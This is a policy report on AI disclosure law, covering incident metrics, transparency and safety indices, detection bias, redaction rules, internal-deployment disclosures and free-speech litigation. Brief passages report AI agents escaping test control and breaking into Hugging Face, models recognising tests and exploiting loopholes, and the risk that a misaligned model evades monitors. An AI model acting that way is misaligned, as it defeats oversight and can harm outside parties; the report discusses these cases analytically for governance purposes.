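Suppose a developer publicly reports that it dealt with 12 incidents. To interpret that number and compare it with other companies' figures, readers need a fixed definition of "incident", since one company might count every blocked request and another only injuries. They also need a denominator, such as the number of users, to put the 12 in proportion, and a reporting period to know whether the incidents happened in a month or over five years. If every company reports the figure in a common format and in the same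 unit, software can collect it.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Without the number of tests, this count can't be turned into a rate. The rate would be about one in ten if OpenAI ran 800 tests, but about one in 100,000 if it ran 8 million.

Most of the disclosure duties also lack at least one of the four:

| Disclosure | Definition | Denominator | Period | Format |
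|---|---|---|---|---|
| State frontier AI frameworks | Ten matters, which companies address in their own terms | None | Yearly review | Free text |
| State transparency reports | Companies choose their own tests | None | One per new model | Free text; machine-readable summaries in Illinois, with no set format |
| California's incident summary | Four categories in the statute | None | Yearly | Free text |
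| EU summary of training content | Fixed list of source types | Not needed | One per model, with updates | Commission template |
| New York City bias audits | Formula for impact ratios | Applicants in each group | Yearly | No common format |

The bias audits come closest to a real metric, and employers can still distort them by pooling their data with other companies'.

### Scoring openness

Companies publish their disclosures as prose, so researchers have read them and turned them into scores. The best known of these is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers developers of general-purpose models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company discloses how much computing power it used for the final training run. Of these indicators, 34 concern the resources that went into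 a model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 what happens once people use it.

Seven companies filled in a report for the researchers, who gathered public information on the other six. Two researchers separately scored each of the 1,300 answers and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies could then correct or add to their disclosures, and their changes raised the average score by almost ten points.

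The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the same time.

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, but the 2025 figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones because Wan and colleagues changed the test. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and some became stricter. In earlier editions, for example, a company could earn a point for describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation". The 2025 edition also added xAI and two Chinese companies, all of which scored below or not far above the previous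 year's lowest scorers.

Comparing the same companies across both years removes the effect of the newcomers. Amazon's score fell by 2 points, Anthropic's by 5, Google's by 6, OpenAI's by 14, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. Stricter indicators could easily explain the small falls. They probably don't explain all of Meta's drop from 60 to 31, reported in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Mistral's fall is harder to interpret because the company filled in a report in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs also clearly disclosed less, publishing its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

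A high score shows how open a company is, not how safe it is. A developer earns the point for publishing a risk evaluation even if the results are terrible, and it can sometimes earn a point by explaining that another company holds the information. IBM's score was for Granite 3.3, and IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at about $10 million, which is tiny by frontier standards. IBM documented its model very thoroughly, but a model of that size was much less likely than a frontier model to help anyone cause a catastrophe.

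### Scoring safety

The Future of Life Institute tries to do the harder task of grading safety itself in its AI Safety Index. The July 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The institute converts its expert panel's letter grades to numbers, from 4.0 for an A to zero for an F, then averages them within each area and across the six areas.

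Anthropic scored highest with a C+ (2.66). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, Meta got a D+, and Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

DeepSeek's F shows how far the two kinds of score can diverge. Wan and colleagues put the company in their middle group, and it ranked third for disclosing computing resources, partly because it described the hardware it used and how long training took. Those facts are useful to researchers, but they don't show that the company has a plan for dangerous capabilities, and the Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework.

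Openness still affects the safety grades, because the reviewers work mostly from public documents. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. A company with excellent safeguards would therefore get a bad grade if it kept them secret, and one that exaggerated its safeguards might get a good grade. The institute doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely publish enough about it.

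The reviewers use their own judgment to weigh the evidence, which lets them discount box-ticking answers but makes the second decimal place of a score almost meaningless. Z.ai's score of 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud's 0.87, for example, do not show that Z.ai is safer. Changes over time are a little more informative than in the transparency index because 35 of the 37 indicators came from the previous edition. But OpenAI's drop from C+ to C may partly reflect changes in the assessment, since the institute had just added indicators on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents, and a new reviewer had joined the panel.

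### Sorting countries into tiers

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) applies a more mechanical method to 24 countries. The organisation is based in Beijing, and its contributors include European researchers and large Chinese technology companies. They looked for 130 specific facts about each country, such as whether it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They then used published rules to turn those facts into a tier from S (the best) to D on each of 22 indicators.

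A country reaches tier A for incident reporting if it has an official channel, a legal duty to report and a public record of officials handling at least one incident since 2024. Only about a quarter of the countries reached tier A or S for incident reporting, compared with more than 40% for disclosure and transparency reports and about two-thirds for setting technical standards.

Anyone can check a tier by looking up the facts behind it, which isn't possible with a reviewer's private judgement. But simple rules can give odd results. A country that handles every report confidentially can't reach tier A on incident reporting, even if its system works well. France, Germany and Italy all get credit for the same EU regulations, so one law can raise three countries' tiers.

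The World Internet Conference warns that failing to find evidence of an arrangement doesn't prove that it is missing. It also declines to combine the tiers into an overall score or ranking. That seems wise, because an overall score would require someone to decide how much weight to give a standards committee relative to a working incident system.

### Common forms

Indices would be easier to compile and more reliable if companies reported the same things in the same way. The OECD runs a voluntary reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process, a set of commitments on advanced AI that the G7 countries agreed to in 2023. (This is separate from the OECD's framework for describing incidents.) Since February 2025, companies have been able to answer a questionnaire on seven topics, including how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers.

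*How are AI developers managing risks?*, a September 2025 OECD paper by Perset and Fialho Esposito, compares the first 20 or so submissions. The submissions answer the same questions, which made the comparison possible, but most answers are free text. A reader can learn that two companies hire outside testers, but not which one tests a larger share of its models. The AI Safety Index uses the framework for a single indicator, which records whether a company submitted a report.

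The EU uses stricter templates, but a template can be too coarse to distinguish companies. In the public summary of training content, developers report the amount of text by ticking one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Most frontier models probably fall in the top range, so the answer hardly distinguishes them. The Code of Practice's form for documenting a model is more precise and covers size, computing power and energy use, but companies don't have to publish it.

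The most useful precedent is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to publish reports on how they moderate content, including the number of complaints about illegal material, the median time they take to act, and the error rates of their automated tools. At first, platforms chose their own categories and reporting periods. In November 2024 the Commission adopted compulsory templates, and platforms had to collect data in the new format from July 2025. The first reports in that format were due in early 2026. The very largest platforms now report twice a year for the same periods, in files that software can read.

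But a common format doesn't guarantee comparable data. Since September 2023, large platforms have also had to send each moderation decision to a public EU database with fixed fields. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined 353 million records that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. A considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most problems. Some fields didn't suit the platforms' needs, and the platforms didn't always use the fields as the Commission intended. The newer templates may have fixed some of this, but two platforms can still interpret the same category differently.

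An earlier German law produced a more striking failure. For the first half of 2018, YouTube and Twitter each reported more than 200,000 complaints about illegal content, while Facebook reported about 1,700. Facebook had counted only complaints made through a special, hard-to-find form and left out those made through its ordinary reporting button. Ranking the three companies by complaints would have made Facebook look far better than the other two. German authorities fined Facebook €2 million in 2019 for the incomplete report.

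### Four possible metrics

A small set of figures would be easier to define and check than 100 indicators. These four cover harm, speed, outside testing and follow-up:

| Metric | What legislators would have to define | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per million users | An incident and an active user | A company that looks less closely finds fewer incidents |
| Median time from detection to report | The moment of detection | A company can delay calling an event an incident |
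| Share of releases tested by outsiders | A release, an outsider and a test | A one-day test counts as much as a two-month test |
| Share of audit findings fixed | A deadline and levels of severity | A company can fix the trivial findings and leave the serious ones |

The incident rate needs a broader definition of an incident than the one in the state laws. If every company reports zero critical safety incidents, readers cannot use the rate to compare their safety. Counting near misses would give larger numbers.

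It also needs user figures that companies don't publish. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 developers gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. The Digital Services Act partly solves this by requiring platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly users in the EU every six months. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025.

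Incidents per user is a poor metric for some risks. A person who asks a chatbot for recipes and a company that runs agents all night each count as one user, although the agents have far more chances to do damage. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they were in a test with no users. Incidents during internal use would need their own rate, perhaps per million hours of agent activity.

Reporting time depends heavily on which event it is measured from. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion 24 days after its monitoring tool first raised an alert about the agents, but only five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Measuring from the first alert would be fairer to the public, although it would sometimes make a company look slow for missing a warning that was obvious only later.

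To define a metric for outside testing, legislators would have to decide whether a paid contractor counts as an outsider. In its latest survey, the Future of Life Institute asks companies to describe their financial and governance ties to each evaluator and to say whether the evaluator depends on their business. A metric could use the same distinctions and report two shares, one for all outside testers and another for those without such ties.

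The last metric has a good precedent in American government. The Government Accountability Office publishes the share of its recommendations that federal agencies have carried out after four years, usually around three-quarters. Illinois could calculate a similar share for AI developers once its audits begin in 2028. The state would have to separate serious findings from minor ones, because otherwise a company that fixed nine spelling mistakes in its framework but ignored one missing test would score 90%.

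This set excludes scores on dangerous-capability tests because a better score may not mean a safer model. Developers run different tests under different conditions, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

### Detection bias

Suppose Company A reports 12 incidents in a year and has 400 million users, while Company B reports three and has 20 million. Company A reports four times as many incidents, but Company B's rate is five times as high, at 0.15 incidents per million users compared with 0.03.

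Suppose A detects 80% of its incidents and B detects only 20%. Then A actually had 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 incidents, and B had 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15. The true rates are 0.0375 per million for A and 0.75 per million for B, so B's is 20 times as high.

This error, called detection bias, arises because the figure depends on how hard a company looks for incidents as well as on how many occur. Here it only made the gap look smaller, but it can also reverse a ranking. Company C, in the table below, has as many users as A but detects only a tenth of its incidents.

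| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 400 million | 20 million | 400 million |
| Reported incidents | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| Reported rate per million | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Share of incidents detected | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| True incidents | 15 | 15 | 40 |
| True rate per million | 0.0375 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

C reports the lowest rate of the three, although its true rate is more than twice A's. If C installed monitoring as good as A's and nothing else changed, it would report 32 incidents the next year instead of four. A newspaper could truthfully describe this as an eightfold rise in reported incidents, and C's managers might regret improving their monitoring.

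With so few incidents, chance can also distort the comparison. If A and B had the same underlying rate and detected incidents equally well, B would still account for three or more of their 15 reported incidents about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the gap. But if B had reported two incidents instead of three, luck would produce a result at least that bad about 14% of the time. Because a single incident can change whether a company looks clearly worse than a rival, one year's figures are a weak basis for a ranking.

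### Managing to the measure

Companies also change their behaviour when people judge them by a number. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. New York's heart surgeons, for example, avoided the sickest patients after the state published death rates. An example from AI is Meta's advertising in April 2025 of a high ranking for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. Meta had earned the ranking with an experimental version tuned for conversation, which differed from the model it released.

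Companies' efforts to raise their score on a measure aren't always bad. The transparency index is meant to encourage them, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the project's website, describes the aim as bringing about more transparency. A company that publishes its energy use to gain a point still tells the public how much energy it used. An incident rate is more dangerous because the easiest way to improve it is to stop looking for incidents.

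One remedy is to estimate how many incidents each company misses. Suppose users and independent researchers, working without A's records, find ten incidents involving its models, and eight of them are among the 12 A reported. A seems to detect about eight in ten incidents, so its estimated total is 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15. If outsiders find five incidents at B and only one is among the three B reported, B seems to detect about a fifth, and its estimated total is also 15. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them and counting how many turn up in the next catch.

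This estimate assumes that the company and the outsiders find incidents independently. In practice both will notice the spectacular ones, so the method will tend to overstate the company's detection rate. It also can't cover incidents inside a company, which outsiders never see. For those, an auditor could stage harmless incidents without warning the monitoring staff. If the staff caught 40 out of 50, the company could publish an 80% detection rate beside its incident rate. Staged incidents may be easier to spot than real ones, but even a rough detection rate would have exposed Company C.

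Another remedy is to publish figures in pairs, so that a company can't easily improve one without making the other worse. For example, a company that waits to classify events as incidents will shorten its time from detection to report but lengthen the time from the start of an incident to its detection. The share of releases tested by outsiders could appear beside the median number of days testers had. Officials could also fine companies for hiding incidents, as German authorities did with Facebook, rather than tie fines to the number of incidents.

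Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments be able to revise or replace the metrics behind legal thresholds, as well as update the numbers, because the technology changes so quickly. Even good disclosure metrics will need replacing for the same reason, but each change makes it harder to compare one year with the next, as happened with the transparency index in 2025. Statisticians who revise a price index often calculate both the old and new versions for an overlapping period. AI companies could likewise report under both definitions for a year whenever a definition changes, so that readers can see how much of a rise or fall comes from the new one.

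## What may companies withhold, and can governments lawfully compel the rest?

A developer that publishes a transparency report in California may redact parts of it, and other filings go only to officials. xAI is arguing in court that California can't compel even the training-data summaries that companies now publish.

### Grounds for redaction

According to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), SB 53 allows a developer to make redactions that are "necessary" to protect:

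- its trade secrets, such as the mix of data behind a model
- its cybersecurity, such as where it keeps the model's weights and who can copy them
- public safety, such as the exact questions that led a model to give useful help with a pathogen
- national security, such as what a government tester learned from classified information

A developer can also redact anything that another law forbids it to publish. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the redacted information. CSIS found that New York and Illinois also let developers publish redacted frameworks.

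Companies can't redact information just because it is embarrassing, but trade secrecy can cover a lot of embarrassing material. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. This can include failures, since a rival could save months by learning that a safeguard didn't work. Martinez (2025) quotes a law blog that described California's law as a clash between "the values of open governance" and trade-secret protection.

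No official has to approve a redaction. The developer must keep the unredacted text for five years, so California's attorney general could demand it in an investigation, but would first need a reason to suspect that the redaction was improper.

### Reports that the public can't request

All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. California also exempts whistleblowers' reports, and only officials with a "specific need to know" may read the internal-use summaries, according to Counsel Stack. Officials may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security.

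There are good reasons for this secrecy. A developer will probably write more frankly if journalists can't request the document, and a quarterly account of a company's weaknesses would be very useful to a thief. But it also keeps the public from judging whether officials acted on what they learned. If a developer warned California that its agents kept escaping from their test environment and nobody replied, voters might never hear about it.

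A time limit would reduce this problem. A report on a weakness the company fixed two years ago is of little use to a thief but could still show whether officials responded. SB 53 sets no date on which the exemption ends.

### Tiered disclosure

Under tiered disclosure, different readers receive different amounts of information about the same thing. For a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the tiers might look like this:

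| Reader | What the reader receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The fact that the developer ran the test, the general result and the main safeguards | Readers can't check the result |
| Regulator | Scores, methods and known weaknesses in the safeguards | Officials may lack the time or expertise to use them |
| Vetted experts | The questions, the answers and access to the model | The developer can usually choose the experts and end their access |

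US frontier laws give the public and regulators some access to information, but experts' access mostly depends on agreements such as Anthropic's with METR. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for internal data from the largest online platforms, and the regulator decides who qualifies. A platform that thinks a request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security can ask the regulator to change the request, but must propose another way to provide the data. Under a similar rule for AI, a regulator, rather than the developer, would choose the experts.

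### Models in internal use

Deciding what a developer may keep secret is hardest for the models it uses in its own work, because outsiders can't test them and details about them may reveal the company's most valuable research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes disclosures for any model that does "privileged tasks", such as writing training code or evaluating other models. The proposal includes models that customers can also use, so a company couldn't avoid the disclosures by releasing the model.

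They sort the information into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Benefit of disclosure | Risk of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on AI-research tests; share of computing power going to internal models | Gives early warning that AI is speeding up AI research | Reveals strategy and may push rivals to go faster |
| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human direction | Shows how much damage a faulty model could do | Reveals valuable working methods and invites criticism |
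| Safety mitigations | Monitoring systems, and attempts to defeat them | Shows whether safeguards work and helps experts find gaps | Helps attackers, or a misaligned model, evade the safeguards |
| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; planned responses to bad behaviour | Shows who controls a powerful system | Embarrasses companies with weak practices, which may discourage them from looking for problems |

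Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by publishing short summaries and giving the details confidentially to regulators or evaluators. A company could also delay some disclosures or report computing power in relative terms instead of exact amounts. They recommend a report at least every 90 days, and sooner if the company's use of internal models changes significantly.

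The argument for secrecy is strongest for safety mitigations. A company reveals little by announcing that it monitors its agents, but publishing what triggers an alarm could do real harm, because language models learn from public text and a future model might be trained on the description. Charnock and colleagues therefore distinguish safeguards meant to catch misbehaviour from training methods that shape a model's behaviour, which are usually safe to describe.

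Public disclosures about capabilities pose a different problem because rivals may react to them. If a laboratory announced that it had moved half its computing power to automated research, its rivals might feel they had to do the same. Telling only the regulator would avoid this, but then the public wouldn't learn about one of the most important changes in the industry.

For companies that won't disclose everything, Charnock and colleagues would give priority to four items:

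- the bad behaviour they monitor for, and how they plan to respond
- how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models
- the safeguards on internal models
- the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews

The last figure would be more useful with a total. If experts review 98% of changes and there are 50,000 changes a month, 1,000 go through without review.

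Charnock and colleagues didn't estimate what the reports would cost, and they acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify them. They still think developers have little incentive to mislead, because regulators could later use the written record against them. That seems optimistic when nobody outside the company can examine the model. METR has since tested the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This is a better check, but it depended on the companies' cooperation.

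### Warnings that plaintiffs can quote

Companies also have reason to say little because their warnings may become evidence against them. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. The nonprofits cite executives' warnings about the danger to humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

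A cautious lawyer would probably conclude from this that executives should stop giving such warnings. A disclosure law could make candour less of a disadvantage, because a company's competitors would have to publish their risks too. Reassuring the public is also legally risky. California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns assurances that the state says were false.

American aviation law bars people suing for damages after a crash from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, which contains its conclusions about the cause, but lets them use its investigators' factual findings. A similar compromise for AI could keep a developer's risk estimates out of damages suits while leaving its test results and logs available. In California, exempting a report from public-records requests doesn't provide this protection, because the state's public-records law doesn't change litigants'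 rights to demand evidence.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits laws that make people speak as well as laws that silence them, and it protects companies too. Courts use three main tests for compelled disclosures, which Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe:

| Test | When it applies | What the government must show |
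|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | "Purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial information | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and isn't unduly burdensome |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

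Most disclosure laws survive the *Zauderer* test, but few laws survive strict scrutiny. A case can therefore depend on whether the judge thinks the disclosure is commercial speech and is factual and uncontroversial. Commercial speech usually means speech closely connected with a sale.

The lenient test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about an Ohio lawyer, Philip Zauderer. He advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require him to add that fact.

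*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) showed the limits of this test. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion was a controversial topic. The Court did not question ordinary safety warnings or factual disclosures about products.

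Lower courts have since treated less political subjects as controversial too. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts struck down mandatory cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and for the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered a law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny and blocked those requirements because they made companies take positions on fiercely disputed subjects. It suggested that a state could still require companies to publish their terms of service and existing moderation policies.

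### The climate ruling of November 2026

The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction on 9 November 2026 in a case about two California climate laws. It allowed the state to make large companies report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It blocked requirements to report emissions by suppliers and customers and to publish reports on climate-related financial risks.

The court treated disclosures of a company's own emissions as commercial speech because they state facts that can matter to investors. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) notes that no company had to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. By contrast, the risk reports required companies to predict laws, lawsuits and reputational damage, and to judge how climate change should affect their business. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves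 Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) says the court regarded these as subjective judgements on a politically disputed subject.

The court also credited studies finding that rules similar to California's emissions reporting requirement had reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%. No comparable figure exists for AI disclosure laws, which could make them harder to defend under intermediate scrutiny.

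The ruling was split and preliminary, and WilmerHale expects further appeals.

### Three AI disclosures under these tests

A training-data summary is fairly easy to defend because it contains facts about the company's own product that customers could use to compare products.

A bias-audit result also looks factual if the law sets the formula. Employers in New York City publish impact ratios without having to say whether their software is biased. The Supreme Court has long treated job advertisements as commercial speech, so a court might well treat information for applicants the same way. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that laws are harder to defend when they require companies to assess possible bias. A law requiring companies to say whether their tools are fair would therefore be riskier than one requiring them to publish a ratio.

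The requirement to publish a frontier AI framework is the hardest to defend because a framework mixes facts with predictions. California can argue that each developer describes its own procedures, chooses its own thresholds and doesn't have to agree that AI is dangerous. The passage in *X Corp.* on existing policies supports this argument. But developers also have to assess catastrophes that have never happened, using the state's definition of a catastrophic risk. A court could compare those assessments with the climate-risk reports, especially since experts disagree about how likely such catastrophes are. The assessments are also only weakly connected to a sale, because most victims wouldn't be customers.

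A court could treat parts of the law differently, as the Ninth Circuit did with emissions. Requirements to publish release dates, existing procedures and completed test results would probably be easier to defend in court than requirements to judge future risks.

Sending those judgements only to officials wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California requirement that online companies write reports assessing risks to children. The state would have kept the reports confidential, but the court still applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement.

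### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI sued over California's training-data law in December 2025. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, the company argued that the law is unconstitutional because it compels speech, destroys property in the form of trade secrets, and is too vague. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* notes that the property claim relies on the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes property.

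On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He concluded the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help the public compare AI models. He also suggested they might be factual and uncontroversial, but he applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the *Zauderer* test, noting that the Supreme Court has rarely used that test outside cases of misleading advertising. He found it too early to decide whether the law demanded more than necessary, and he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free speech claim.

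The property argument has some support. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law requiring tobacco companies to list each brand's ingredients, because it would have destroyed their trade secrets without compensation. But AB 2013 requires only high-level summaries, and xAI will find it hard to show that publishing a summary as vague as its own destroyed anything valuable.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California replied that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the state. According to Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), its brief argues for relaxed review of laws that promote accurate information about commercial products.

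November's climate ruling should help California defend AB 2013, because the court treated facts about a company's own operations as commercial speech. But the court didn't decide whether the *Zauderer* test applied, leaving open the main question about how closely judges should review AB 2013.

Transformer reports that a broad ruling for xAI could also threaten the frontier laws SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, although the case isn't about them. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for a group that filed a brief against xAI, thinks California will probably win. He worries that companies could still disrupt disclosure by repeatedly asking courts to suspend laws while models quickly become more capable. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) found no decision by 28 November, ten days after xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal's ruling.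 AB 2013 remains in force during the appeal.

xAI also sued over Colorado's 2024 act on 9 April 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit*. Five weeks later, Colorado replaced that act with a narrower one.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override state laws, a power known as pre-emption. A president generally can't do this by executive order, but can pressure the states.

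In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. In the order, he also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might compel disclosure in violation of the First Amendment, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard. The commission regulates communications, so its authority over AI developers is doubtful.

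CSIS reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended a light-touch national law that would override existing and future state AI laws. Members of Congress have since tried several versions of this bargain, in which companies accept federal duties and states lose some powers.

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and states couldn't make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording would probably cover the state frontier laws but might not cover rules on how employers and lenders use AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page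 draft would require twice-yearly audits of leading developers, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Another House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have the Federal Trade Commission set rules on training-data disclosure. These are among dozens of AI bills in Congress (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

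### One national rule or many state rules

Supporters of a national rule argue that companies shouldn't have to follow a different law in every state. That argument is weak for the frontier laws, since California, New York and Illinois require nearly the same documents, but stronger for deployer rules, which differ much more between states.

A stronger argument for federal rules is that the federal government has expertise a state emergency office would struggle to match. It has classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from five leading developers before release.

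States have moved faster, however. CSIS argues that their laws are useful experiments from which Congress can learn. A three-year ban on such laws, if passed in early 2027, would block the first two years of Illinois's independent audits, for example, which begin in 2028. The draft's own audits could make up for this only if they were at least as thorough.

A federal disclosure law wouldn't avoid the free-speech problem either, because the First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states. If the Ninth Circuit ruled broadly for xAI, lawyers could use the same reasoning against the federal law.

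Congress had not passed a law restricting AI by early November. Unless it or a court intervenes, SB 53 stays in force and the New York and Illinois acts take effect on 1 January 2027. The current Congress ends two days later, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. Claims Journal reported in November that Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills once they take control of Congress. Trump could veto any that pass.
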